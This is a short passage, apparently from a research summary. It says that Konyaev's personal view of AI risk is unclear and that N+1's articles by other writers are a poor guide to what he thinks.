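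Konyaev's own view of AI risk is unclear because the searches did not cover his interviews, lectures or posts. N+1's articles are a poor guide to it, because other people write them and the number of stories an editor runs about a danger may not reflect how serious he thinks it is.
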